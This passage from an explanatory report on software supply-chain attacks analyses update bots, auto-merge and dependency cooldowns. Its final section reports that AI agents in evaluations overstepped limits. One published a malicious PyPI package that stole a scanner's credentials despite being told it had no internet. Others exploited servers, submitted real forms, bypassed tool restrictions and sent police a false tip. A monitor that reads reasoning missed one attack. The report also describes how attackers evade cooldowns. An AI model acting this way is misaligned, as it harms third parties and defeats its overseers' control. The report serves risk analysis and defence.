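The ChainDrop worm also attached provenance that it had generated itself to packages it republished, according to Likhith. A tool that only checks whether provenance exists would accept these packages. Santos-Grueiro found the same weakness in pnpm's rule against versions with weaker evidence than earlier ones. In the reconstructed attacks, the rule flagged 17 of the 41 harmful versions, including both versions of axios, but the attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of the 17 by using the access they already had to add evidence. The rule missed the harmful versions of chalk and debug because neither package had an earlier record to compare. In a wider survey, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had such a record.

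The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland argues that short-lived identities would not have protected axios, since the attacker was acting as the maintainer and the release would have been signed. The keyv case makes this plausible. But short-lived identities would have forced the attacker to put the harmful change through the project's repository, where others could have seen it and a rule could have blocked it.

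The keyv attacker pushed to the main branch without anyone's approval. A rule that required approval for all pushes, including those by administrators, would have blocked that push, although an attacker with the maintainer's account might have been able to turn the rule off. Provenance is most useful with such a rule, because provenance ties a release to a commit and the rule ensures that a second person has approved the commit. The provenance record also let investigators identify which commit had gone into keyv 6.0.0.

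### Maintainers who sabotaged their own packages

Maintainers have published some harmful versions themselves, without anyone stealing an account. In January 2022, the maintainer of colors, an npm package that colours text in a terminal, published a version with an endless loop that printed garbled text. The same maintainer emptied faker, a package that generates made-up test data. The maintainer had earlier complained that large companies used this work without paying.

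In March 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc, a package that lets programs exchange messages, protested the invasion of Ukraine by publishing versions that tried to overwrite files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Later versions left a text file with a protest message on users' computers. Some of these later versions reached users of Vue, a popular tool for building websites, through a version range.

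Tests would probably have stopped the colors update, since a program stuck in an endless loop does not finish its tests. The destructive version of node-ipc would probably have passed tests on any CI server outside the two targeted countries. It was also numbered as a patch release, so a typical merge rule would have accepted it.

Checking the publisher's identity would not have stopped these versions, because the rightful owner published each one. A second maintainer who could block a release might have helped, but many packages have only one maintainer. Downstream projects could only read the code or wait for others to find the problem, and GitHub's article lists sabotage by maintainers among the attacks that a waiting period does little to stop.

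### How much each route contributed

Only the axios attack has a published count of automatic merges. For the other attacks, what is known about how the harmful versions spread still shows where auto-merge could have played a part and where it could not.

| Case | Automatic merging | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| axios | 50 of 527 analysed repositories | 313 direct pushes, 45 bot updates merged by people, and an unknown number of installations with no commit |
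| Trivy action | Bots proposed harmful versions and moved some pins, but no count of merges exists | CI ran the harmful action before any merge, and stolen tokens then led to more than 47 infected npm packages |
| chalk and debug | No count | No count |
| ChainDrop | Not needed to publish any infected version, and no count of installations it caused | Stolen credentials for 433 packages, a hijacked maintainer account for 11 |
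| colors, faker and node-ipc | No count | Version ranges brought in some of the harmful releases, with no overall count |

If every project in the axios sample had turned off auto-merge, most of the 50 automatic merges would probably not have happened before npm removed the harmful version. But the bots would still have opened their pull requests, and CI would still have run the attacker's code in many of them. Projects that installed axios through a version range would have been just as exposed.

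## Waiting before adopting a new version

npm removed the harmful versions of axios within three hours, so a project that refused to install anything less than a day old would have avoided them. Developers call such a rule a cooldown, a set waiting time between the publication of a version and its adoption. With a cooldown, nobody at the theatre has to read the code of tidy-dates. But someone else has to find any harmful code, and the registry has to remove it, before the wait ends.

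### Cooldowns in update bots

Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited until a new version has been on its registry for at least three days before proposing a version update. If tidy-dates 2.3.1 appears on a Monday morning, the theatre gets the pull request on Thursday at the earliest. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, Dependabot still opens security updates immediately, and a team can choose a different wait or none.

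Dependabot has let teams set a wait since July 2025, with separate lengths for major, minor and patch updates. Renovate has offered one since 2019. According to Tanaka and colleagues, Renovate's wait was originally meant to avoid failed builds when an npm publisher withdrew a new version. Renovate's "best practices" settings now include a three-day wait for npm packages. Snyk, a security company whose tools also propose upgrades, waits 21 days and doesn't let customers change the length, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

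Renovate applies the waiting period to each version separately. It proposes a version once that version is old enough, even if newer ones are still waiting, so frequent releases don't block a package's updates indefinitely. By default, it doesn't create a branch before then, which also keeps the new code off the CI server.

A cooldown depends on an accurate publication date, which bots may not have for GitHub Actions. Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind an action's tag, so a 100-day-old commit passes a seven-day wait even if the action's owner released it yesterday. Renovate warns that if an attacker moves an existing tag to new code, the bot may count from the original release date and propose the attacker's commit immediately. The attacker who compromised tj-actions moved tags in this way, so a cooldown may do little to protect pinned actions that a bot keeps up to date.

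### Cooldowns in package managers

A bot's cooldown covers only the updates that the bot proposes. If a project accepts a range of versions, an install can still pull in tidy-dates 2.3.1 within minutes of its release, while Dependabot is waiting. A developer who installs a package by hand also bypasses the bot. JHipster's CI ran the harmful version of axios half an hour before Dependabot proposed it, and a waiting period set in the package manager would probably have prevented that.

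Transitive dependencies are another reason to set a wait in both Renovate and npm, because npm chooses their versions when Renovate updates tidy-dates. Renovate gives npm a cut-off date, and npm ignores anything newer. But if the lockfile already contains a package newer than the cut-off, npm fails. Renovate then retries without the date and logs a warning. Renovate's wait also doesn't apply when it refreshes a whole lockfile, according to its *Security Presets*.

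Package managers added this feature quickly. For JavaScript, pnpm and Yarn introduced a wait in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. The main Python installers also have one, and Ruby's Bundler added one in June 2026. Rust's version is still experimental, and *package managers need to cool down* found no sign of plans for the Java tools Maven and Gradle. Most of these waits are optional, but pnpm made a one-day wait the default in version 11.

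The settings are easy to get wrong. They have at least fourteen names, and the wait is set in days in npm, minutes in pnpm and seconds in Bun. A developer who copied a value of 7 from npm's setting into pnpm's would wait seven minutes instead of seven days.

The two waits can also conflict. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes Dependabot updates that fail because of caniuse-lite, a transitive dependency with a new version almost every day. Dependabot puts the newest version in the lockfile, and pnpm then blocks the install because that version is less than a day old.

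### What a short wait would have stopped

GitHub justifies its choice of a three-day wait partly by citing the volume of malware. Its database gained more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. But the count doesn't separate hijacked packages from those that attackers created themselves, and a bot wouldn't propose an attacker-created package to a project that had never used it.

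GitHub also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. The review is almost certainly the blog post *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, which covers the same number of incidents over the same years and includes all the examples GitHub takes from the review. The post estimates how long the harmful code was available in each case and concludes that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of the attacks, reduced exposure in two and had no effect on the other eight.

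Dependabot's default is three days, and a recount of the post's list for that wait gives a weaker result:

| How long the harmful code was available | Incidents | Blocked by 3 days? | Blocked by 7 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days or less | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| "About three days" or "days" | 2 | Uncertain | Yes |
| About five days | 1 | No | Yes |
| Varied, or days to weeks | 2 | Partly | Partly |
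| Weeks, months or years | 3 | No | No |
| Not a harmful release of a package or action | 5 | No | No |

A three-day wait would therefore have blocked eight to ten of the 21 cases. The last row understates how well cooldowns work, because it includes five cases such as the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers altered a company's own product. Without them, the result is eight to ten of 16.

Some of the successes are doubtful, however. The post counts tj-actions as an attack that a seven-day wait would have blocked, but workflows that used the moved tags received the harmful code without a new version that a bot could have delayed. The times are also rough. The post gives about four hours for axios, but npm removed the harmful code after just under three. It gives about a day for an attack on the build tool Nx, while Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026)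 gives around four hours.

In November 2025, William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. A three-day wait would have outlasted all 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour wait would have been enough to avoid the axios and Nx attacks.

All these lists leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so they overstate the share of attacks that a short wait would stop. They are good evidence about fast, easily noticed attacks, which are also the kind that update bots have helped spread.

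Many companies adopt versions within that dangerous period. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used a new version of at least one dependency within a day of its release.

### Who had set a cooldown before it became the default

Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 of the most-starred GitHub repositories that had a working Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, ten months after the cooldown feature became available, 135 of them (9.2%) had adopted it. The largest monthly increases were in March and April, around the time of the axios attack. Less popular projects may have adopted cooldowns less often.

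A repository can set a different wait for each package system it uses. Of the 244 such settings with a general delay, 157 (64.3%) used seven days, and the rest ranged from two to 42 days. Fewer than a tenth of configurations had separate waits for major, minor or patch updates. One repository's configuration file had "default" instead of "default-days", which produced no delay, so the researchers left that repository out of the study.

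The researchers found a stated reason for 92 of the 135 adoptions, and 83 of those reasons involved security. But in 43 cases the developers were responding to a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for known mistakes. One such linter, zizmor, warns by default about any wait shorter than seven days. Seven days may therefore be popular partly because of that default, and Tanaka and colleagues caution that their data don't show it is the best length for a wait.

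Projects with more contributors and more Dependabot pull requests were more likely to adopt a cooldown. Projects that use GitHub's auto-merge have the most to gain from one, because nobody is likely to hold an update back, but they were not clearly more likely to adopt one after the researchers accounted for other differences. The new default matters most for these projects, since their developers no longer have to think of adding a cooldown.

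None of the 135 repositories that adopted a cooldown had abandoned it by the end of the study, though three had removed it temporarily while investigating why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests. When developers changed the length of a general delay, they always raised it to seven days.

### If everyone waits, who finds the harm?

Critics argue that a cooldown works only because other people install new versions without waiting. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* describes those people as unpaid testers who get hacked so that more cautious users can learn from it. Critics say that if every project waited three days, nobody would install tidy-dates 2.3.1 in that time, and any harm would appear on the fourth day instead of the first.

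Woodruff replies that cooldowns rely on companies that scan new releases, not on victims. InfoQ's *GitHub Introduces Default "Cooldown" Policy for Dependabot Version Updates* quotes this reply from a Hacker News discussion. Scanners can download and inspect a package without adopting it, and security companies compete to report attacks first.

The axios attack supports this reply, because Socket's scanner flagged the malicious dependency before any axios user could be infected. But npm took hours to remove the harmful version of axios. A cooldown is useful even when a scanner works immediately, because people need time to confirm the finding and remove the package.

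The reply is weaker for harm that shows up only in use. No malware scanner would check whether tidy-dates misreads a date, for example, and the theatre would probably hear of the error from customers. If everyone waited equally long, nobody would discover such a fault during the wait. But projects wait for different lengths of time, so some will still adopt new versions early.

Critics also disagree among themselves about whether the detection works. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) rejected Woodruff's description of cooldowns as free and highly effective, and accepted only that they were easy. Others object that GitHub owns npm and should be able to detect malware without making everyone wait. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports one answer, that a delay doesn't depend on keeping detection rules up to date with attackers'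 latest disguises. That is true of the delay itself, but somebody still has to recognise the malware before the delay ends.

### Slower repairs

A cooldown delays good code as well as bad. Exempting security updates reduces this problem, but a bot can identify a security fix only after someone publishes an advisory about the vulnerability. Before that, the fix may be available in what looks like an ordinary release, which the cooldown would delay.

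*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt security fixes. The median was 10.4 days after release in projects that had configured Dependabot's version updates, 73.2 days in those with evidence only of its security updates, and 110.6 days in those with no sign of Dependabot. Projects that configure version updates may also be more attentive in other ways. Even so, waiting three days before adopting each new version would delay fixes far less than giving up version updates and relying on advisories.

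Whether three days matter depends on how fast attackers act. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck identified as exploited in the first half of 2026. The starting point was the publication of each vulnerability's CVE, its entry in the standard public catalogue:

| First evidence of exploitation | Share of the 495 |
|---|---|
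| On or before the day of publication | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days after | 15.2% |
| More than 31 days after | 61.4% |

The later two shares come from the full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The median time to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a mean of minus seven days, which means attacks began on average a week before a patch existed. The two figures cover different sets of vulnerabilities, and a minority of very early attacks can pull a mean far below a median.

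Attackers exploit few vulnerabilities. For every 100 that appeared in the catalogue, VulnCheck added about 1.4 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. A third of those on the list were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins, so the figures may not apply well to npm packages. They suggest that waiting a few days is harmless for most fixes but dangerous for a few, which is a good reason to exempt security updates from the wait.

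A waiting period in the package manager can interfere with that exemption. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a team whose 24-hour wait blocked an urgent fix until the developers added an exception. Another post, *dependency cooldown considered harmful*, describes a deadlock in projects that also scan for vulnerabilities. The scan fails the build because the old version has a known flaw, while the cooldown hides the fixed version. According to the post, no configuration can solve this.

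Some tools let updates skip the waiting period. When Dependabot opens a security update, it sets the wait in pnpm and Yarn to zero. Hex, Elixir's package manager, lifts the wait for a package if the locked version has an advisory. Rust's experimental version of the feature lets a developer request an exact new version and records that choice in the lockfile, so developers don't have to remember to maintain a separate list of exceptions.

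### A worked comparison of 0, 3 and 14 days

The best wait depends on how much a project stands to lose from harmful versions and from late repairs. A simple model adds the two:

```
expected yearly loss =
    chance of adopting a harmful version
      × share still available after the wait
      × damage
  + security fixes delayed
      × chance that someone exploits the flaw by then
      × chance of being hit during the wait
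      × damage
```

Suppose, for illustration, that the theatre has a 2% chance each year of adopting a harmful version if it doesn't wait, and that each successful attack costs it £100,000. Of the 16 incidents that remained in the recount above, eight clearly ended within three days and 11 within 14, so a three-day wait would leave about 50% of attacks and a 14-day wait about 30%.

Suppose also that the theatre receives 20 security fixes a year. About 1.4% of vulnerabilities are exploited. By VulnCheck's figures, roughly 25% of those are under attack by the third day and 30% by the fourteenth, assuming attacks in the first month are evenly spread. Suppose that each day the theatre waits to fix such a flaw, it has a 1% chance of being attacked.

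| Wait | Loss from harmful versions | Loss from delaying every fix | Total | Total if 90% of fixes skip the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| 3 days | £1,000 | £210 | £1,210 | £1,020 |
| 14 days | £600 | £1,180 | £1,780 | £720 |

If the theatre delays every fix, a three-day wait is the best of these options. If most fixes are exempt from the wait, 14 days becomes the best, because the longer wait then delays few fixes.

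The result is sensitive to the invented inputs. If the daily chance of an attack were 5% instead of 1%, delaying every fix for three days would cost about £2,050 in total, slightly more than not waiting. With the exemption, three days would cost about £1,110 and 14 days about £1,190. The model also omits ordinary bugs, though waiting can keep out new ones or delay fixes for existing ones.

### Attacks that get around the wait

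An attacker who knows that projects wait three days can write code that does nothing for a week. Datadog expects patient attackers to do this as cooldowns become common. The person who put the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, had spent two years earning its maintainer's trust, which is longer than any practical cooldown.

Scanners can still find malicious code that is set to run later, so the attacker risks discovery before the code has done anything. That risk depends largely on how well the attacker hides the code. Recent attacks have been easy to spot partly because they used installation scripts. Version 12 of npm turns these scripts off by default, which will stop many such attacks but also gives attackers a reason to put their code in the package's normal functions. Datadog notes that code which doesn't run on installation takes longer to discover, so past exposure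 windows may be a poor guide to future ones.

The exemption for security updates also lets an attacker avoid the wait. Suppose an attacker controls tidy-dates when somebody reports a real vulnerability in it. The attacker could publish a version that fixes the vulnerability but also steals passwords, and Dependabot would propose it as soon as an advisory listed it as the fix. A project with auto-merge could adopt it within minutes. When Dependabot sets the package manager's wait to zero for a security update, the update might also bring in a brand-new version of month-names.

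None of the attacks described earlier used this route, and it is harder than publishing an ordinary update. The attacker needs a believable vulnerability and an advisory that points to the harmful version. Dependabot would also skip a harmful 2.3.5 if a clean 2.3.4 had already fixed the flaw. Security updates are far less frequent than version updates, so a team could keep the exemption and still require a person to approve them.

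### Holding new versions at the registry

A delay at the registry would protect everyone, including people who have never heard of cooldowns. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes an upload queue that would hold each new version for some days before anyone could install it. Scanners, volunteers and the package's other maintainers could inspect it in the meantime. Under the proposal, companies could pay for a faster review.

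The Linux distribution Debian already uses roughly this kind of queue. New packages usually spend two to ten days in its "unstable" collection before they move to "testing". On a smaller scale, gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers an address where new versions appear only after 48 hours. A queue would remove the free-rider problem, since nobody could install a version early by accident. But somebody would still have to find the harm, and the registry would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue.

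npm has chosen a much shorter hold. On 28 July 2026, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan each new version before anyone could install it. This typically takes about five minutes, and sometimes 15 or more. Depending on the result, npm publishes the version, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it.

According to registry times reported by the security company Corgea (2026), someone published harmful versions of four npm packages at 09:25 UTC on 7 September, and npm replaced them at about 13:50. The file that carried the worm was identical to one from an attack in May. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that the security company Aikido recognised the file by its hash, which had been public for months. Comparing a file's hash with a list of known ones is one of the simplest checks a scanner can make. npm did not respond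 to ITPro's request for comment before publication, so it is unclear why npm missed the file.

In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware had expected the new scan to catch reused code like this. It welcomed the change but doubted that five minutes would be enough to run a package and watch what it did. It also quoted a GitHub engineer who had written in April that npm already scanned every version. The engineer said a person confirmed each detection because even a 1% false alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. GitHub has not published a detection rate for the new system.

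The four September versions were available for nearly four and a half hours. Dependabot's three-day wait would have kept them out of version updates, and pnpm's default one-day wait would also have blocked fresh installations.

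## Whether an AI agent's own harmful change could spread this way

People planned every attack described so far. A coding agent could also write a harmful change with no attacker involved. It might take a dangerous shortcut to finish its task, or pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

Suppose the maintainers of tidy-dates ask an agent to stop the package returning outdated results from its cache, a folder of saved results. The agent adds a line that empties the folder whenever the package starts. If a project's settings leave the cache folder's name blank, the line empties the project's own folder instead. The tests always include a folder name, so they pass, and the change goes out as a patch release.

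To do damage in other projects, a change like this has to get through several stages:

```
harmful agent changes that reach other projects =
    agent changes to widely used packages
      × share that are harmful
      × share of those that pass tests and approval
      × share of those that go out in a release
      × share of those that others adopt before anyone notices
```

Multiplying the average pass rates for each stage from separate studies would underestimate the share of harmful changes that pass every stage, because a subtle fault that passes one stage tends to pass the others. Suppose 90% of harmful changes are obvious and fail every check, while the other 10% are subtle and have a 90% chance of passing each of three checks. Each check on its own would let through 9% of all harmful changes, so multiplying the averages gives 9% × 9% × 9%, or about 0.07%. The share that passes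 all three is actually 10% × 90% × 90% × 90%, or about 7.3%, which is 100 times as much.

### The evidence for each stage

Agents can get changes into popular projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues began with 6,774 agent-written pull requests that 891 GitHub projects, each with more than 500 stars, merged between December 2024 and July 2025. They cite an estimate that 22–29% of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026, so the number of such merges has probably grown. However, stars are an imperfect guide to risk, because a popular application may have no other projects that depend on it.

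The evidence that faulty agent changes pass tests and approval is also strong. About 4.5% of the merges the researchers followed needed a fix within 30 days. At the time of merging, the faulty pull requests looked much like the others, differing mainly in the number of commits. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A team could have a person review pull requests with many commits, but the change to the tidy-dates cache would need only one. Many of the 203 faults may have been trivial, so the 4.5% figure is weak evidence about dangerous changes.

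There is less evidence about releases. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues traced changes from the merge to the fix, so their data do not show how many of the faults reached a published version. No one seems to have counted the packages that release automatically after a merge.

Once a faulty version is out, other projects have plenty of time to adopt it. Of the fixes that came within 30 days of the merge, half took more than a week, which is longer than a seven-day cooldown. The comparison is rough because the release may come later than the merge. But while a seven-day cooldown would have stopped most of the recent malware, an ordinary fault can easily go unfixed for longer than that.

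### An agent that published malware

At least one agent has put harmful code on a public registry by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It found setup notes with instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It then wrote a malicious package with that name and put it on the public registry so that the company's computers would install it.

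To publish the package, the model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. The first email providers it tried required a phone number, and it tried but failed to find money for one. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and uploaded the package.

The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them. The model's code stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

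No maintainer had to merge or approve anything, because the model created both the account and the package. The damage was limited because no existing project depended on the new package, so no update bot would have proposed it and no project's version range would have included it. The case is strong evidence that an agent can publish to a registry without help. But Anthropic had asked the model to attack something and had run it without the safeguards that protect its public products, so the case is weak evidence about what agents do when given an ordinary task, such as fixing a date converter.

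Anthropic first blamed the incident mainly on the faulty configuration. In September 2026, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the model had also behaved recklessly and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers replayed parts of the exercise and edited the record to show more clearly that the internet was real. The model continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous.

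Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It searched about 481 million records of its models' work, including tests and training, and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. The size of the search is reassuring, although an earlier, smaller search missed one of the four.

### Agents that install other people's malware

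Agents can also help spread harmful code that somebody else wrote. GitGuardian helped investigate a case that followed an attack on LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to AI models. A coding agent was working on a machine-learning experiment that used LiteLLM. It updated the project's lockfile, and the update downloaded and ran the compromised version. The company's security team did not monitor the experiment, and the infection was noticed only because the system was under an unusual load.

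In this case the agent did the work of an update bot, and a person who ran the same command would have installed the same malware. But an agent may choose its own method, whereas an update bot follows a configuration file. If a team has set a cooldown in uv, a Python installer, an agent that uses pip instead can bypass it. GitGuardian recommends setting a cooldown in every package manager on the machine, including those the team never uses. An agent could still override the setting, but it would be less likely to bypass the cooldown by accident.

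This case shows that one agent could write a faulty release and others could install it. As a single case, it does not show how often agents update dependencies without being asked.

Attackers can also use a release to target the agents themselves. In July 2025, Amazon shipped a version of its Q extension, an AI coding assistant, with a destructive prompt that an attacker had inserted. This was not an agent going wrong by itself, but the harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language, which a scanner that looks for malicious code could miss.

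### How an agent's mistake differs from malware

Some features of the tidy-dates change would make it easier to find than password-stealing malware, whose author tries to hide both the code and its effects. The agent has hidden nothing, so anyone who opens the diff can see the line that empties the folder. A team whose files disappear will notice quickly, and its bug report may name the version responsible.

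Automatic defences would find little sign of harm. Many legitimate packages delete folders, so the line that does so here would match no malware signature. The release would come from the usual account through the usual workflow, with a valid provenance record. A cooldown would help only if someone who installed the release without waiting ran into the problem and reported it.

An agent pursuing its own goal might hide its work as an attacker does. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes case studies in which models acted against their users' instructions, for example to protect another model, and mentions hiding a code change as one behaviour developers can now look for. In the four cybersecurity incidents, however, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. Recklessness is therefore much better documented than hidden goals, at least in actions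 that affected real systems.

A reckless agent can still mislead the program that checks its work. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the attack through PyPI, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. An AI reviewer that reads the description of a pull request could make the same mistake. A team could have it judge the code before giving it the author's explanation.

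### One change that spreads, or many copies that err separately

A harmful version of tidy-dates is a single change that reaches many projects. Copies of one AI model can also produce the same fault in many unrelated projects. For example, if a thousand teams ask the same model to write a cache, some of them may get the same careless line.

The two problems need different remedies. A registry can remove a bad version of tidy-dates, and a cooldown can keep it out. When the fault is in a thousand separate pieces of code, there is no single version to remove or delay, so each team has to find the fault in its own code. The company that makes the model can correct the model, but this does not repair code that teams have already merged.

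In some of Anthropic's incidents, a model repeated the same mistake. In four separate runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target. In all four, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an unreleased model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times in the same evaluation, the copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead.

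Copies of a model share the same training, so they share any habits they learned from it. Anthropic is now removing or repairing training tasks that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

Anthropic also measured how often the behaviour recurs. In a recreated version of the PyPI type of exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, engaged in such behaviour about 30% of the time. If each copy acts harmfully with probability *p*, and the copies' choices are otherwise independent, the probability that at least one of *n* copies does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

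| Copies in the same situation | *p* = 80% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 1% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The 1% column is illustrative. Even if a model rarely errs, at least one copy probably will when enough copies face the same situation, though fewer copies will be affected. The 80% and 30% figures come from an exercise designed to tempt the models, so they don't measure rates in ordinary programming.

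Copies of a model do not always make the same mistake, because they may see different information. Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the output of each step in the PyPI incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely than the one that had carried out the attack to recognise that a system was real. A fresh copy of the model that wrote a change may therefore be a useful reviewer when the original copy has gone wrong during a long task. It would help less if every copy had learned the same false rule, such as the simplified leap-year rule.

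The two problems can also combine. If copies of one model maintain many packages, each copy could release a version with the same fault, and each version could then spread to other projects.

### What Anthropic and METR report about agents' behaviour

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported less serious cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effect on the outside world.

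Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run commands there and finish its calculations. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

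None of the four kinds involves changing a software package, but the same habit could matter in a repository. A persistent agent whose pull request couldn't be merged without approval might look for a workflow that gives approvals, or a stored key that lets it push directly to the main branch. Teams can guard against this by limiting what the agent's account can do, whatever instructions they give it.

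Such behaviour seems rare in everyday work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, which could still mean nearly 100 in every million. But in coding tests that supplied the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

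Since the incidents, Anthropic has built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It has also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The Tribune reports that in Anthropic's tests, its blocking tools stopped all the cases in the October report. But Anthropic already knew about those cases, and its controls do not govern other companies' agents.

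In its *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment of catastrophic risk, Anthropic counts reviews of pull requests among the measures that can block harmful actions inside the company. It argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use of its models than from its own use of them. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report.

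METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They worked only from Anthropic's report, which they found far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

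These judgements are about catastrophes and don't rule out lesser harm. A version of tidy-dates that deleted files on ten thousand computers would be serious for their owners but fall far short of a catastrophe. METR's main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable.

### Reasons to doubt that such a change would spread far

Most agent-written code never gets into a widely used package. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues drew their sample from a collection of more than 450,000 pull requests, of which popular projects merged only 6,774, or about 1.5%. Much of the rest belongs to projects that few people follow, where a fault usually harms only the owner. Still, popular projects merged thousands of agent-written pull requests in about seven months.

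Many releases also require a person, which can stop a chain of automatic merges. The faulty cache code cannot spread itself either. It has no way to steal a maintainer's key and publish further packages, as the ChainDrop worm did. It would most likely spread only one step, to projects whose version ranges accept the faulty release.

Some sceptics doubt that AI agents have goals of their own. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence of such goals in the best-known incidents, such as the July 2026 one in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It says new risks will probably look much like old ones, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. GitGuardian similarly argues that AI changes the scale of existing threats more than their nature.

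This is a good argument against assuming that an agent will plan to infect other projects, but it is weaker against the cache example, which requires no plan. A tired volunteer could write the same line, and the same merge rules would let it through. Agents add to the danger because they write far more changes than volunteers can and repeat a mistake wherever the same task comes up.

The sceptics' strongest practical point is that maintainers can roll back a bad release quickly. Once somebody reports the missing files, the maintainers of tidy-dates can publish a repaired version within the hour. That will not restore the files, and somebody has to notice the problem first, which can take a long time. On 18 July 2026, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip did little harm because the police system marked it as spam, but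 according to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later.
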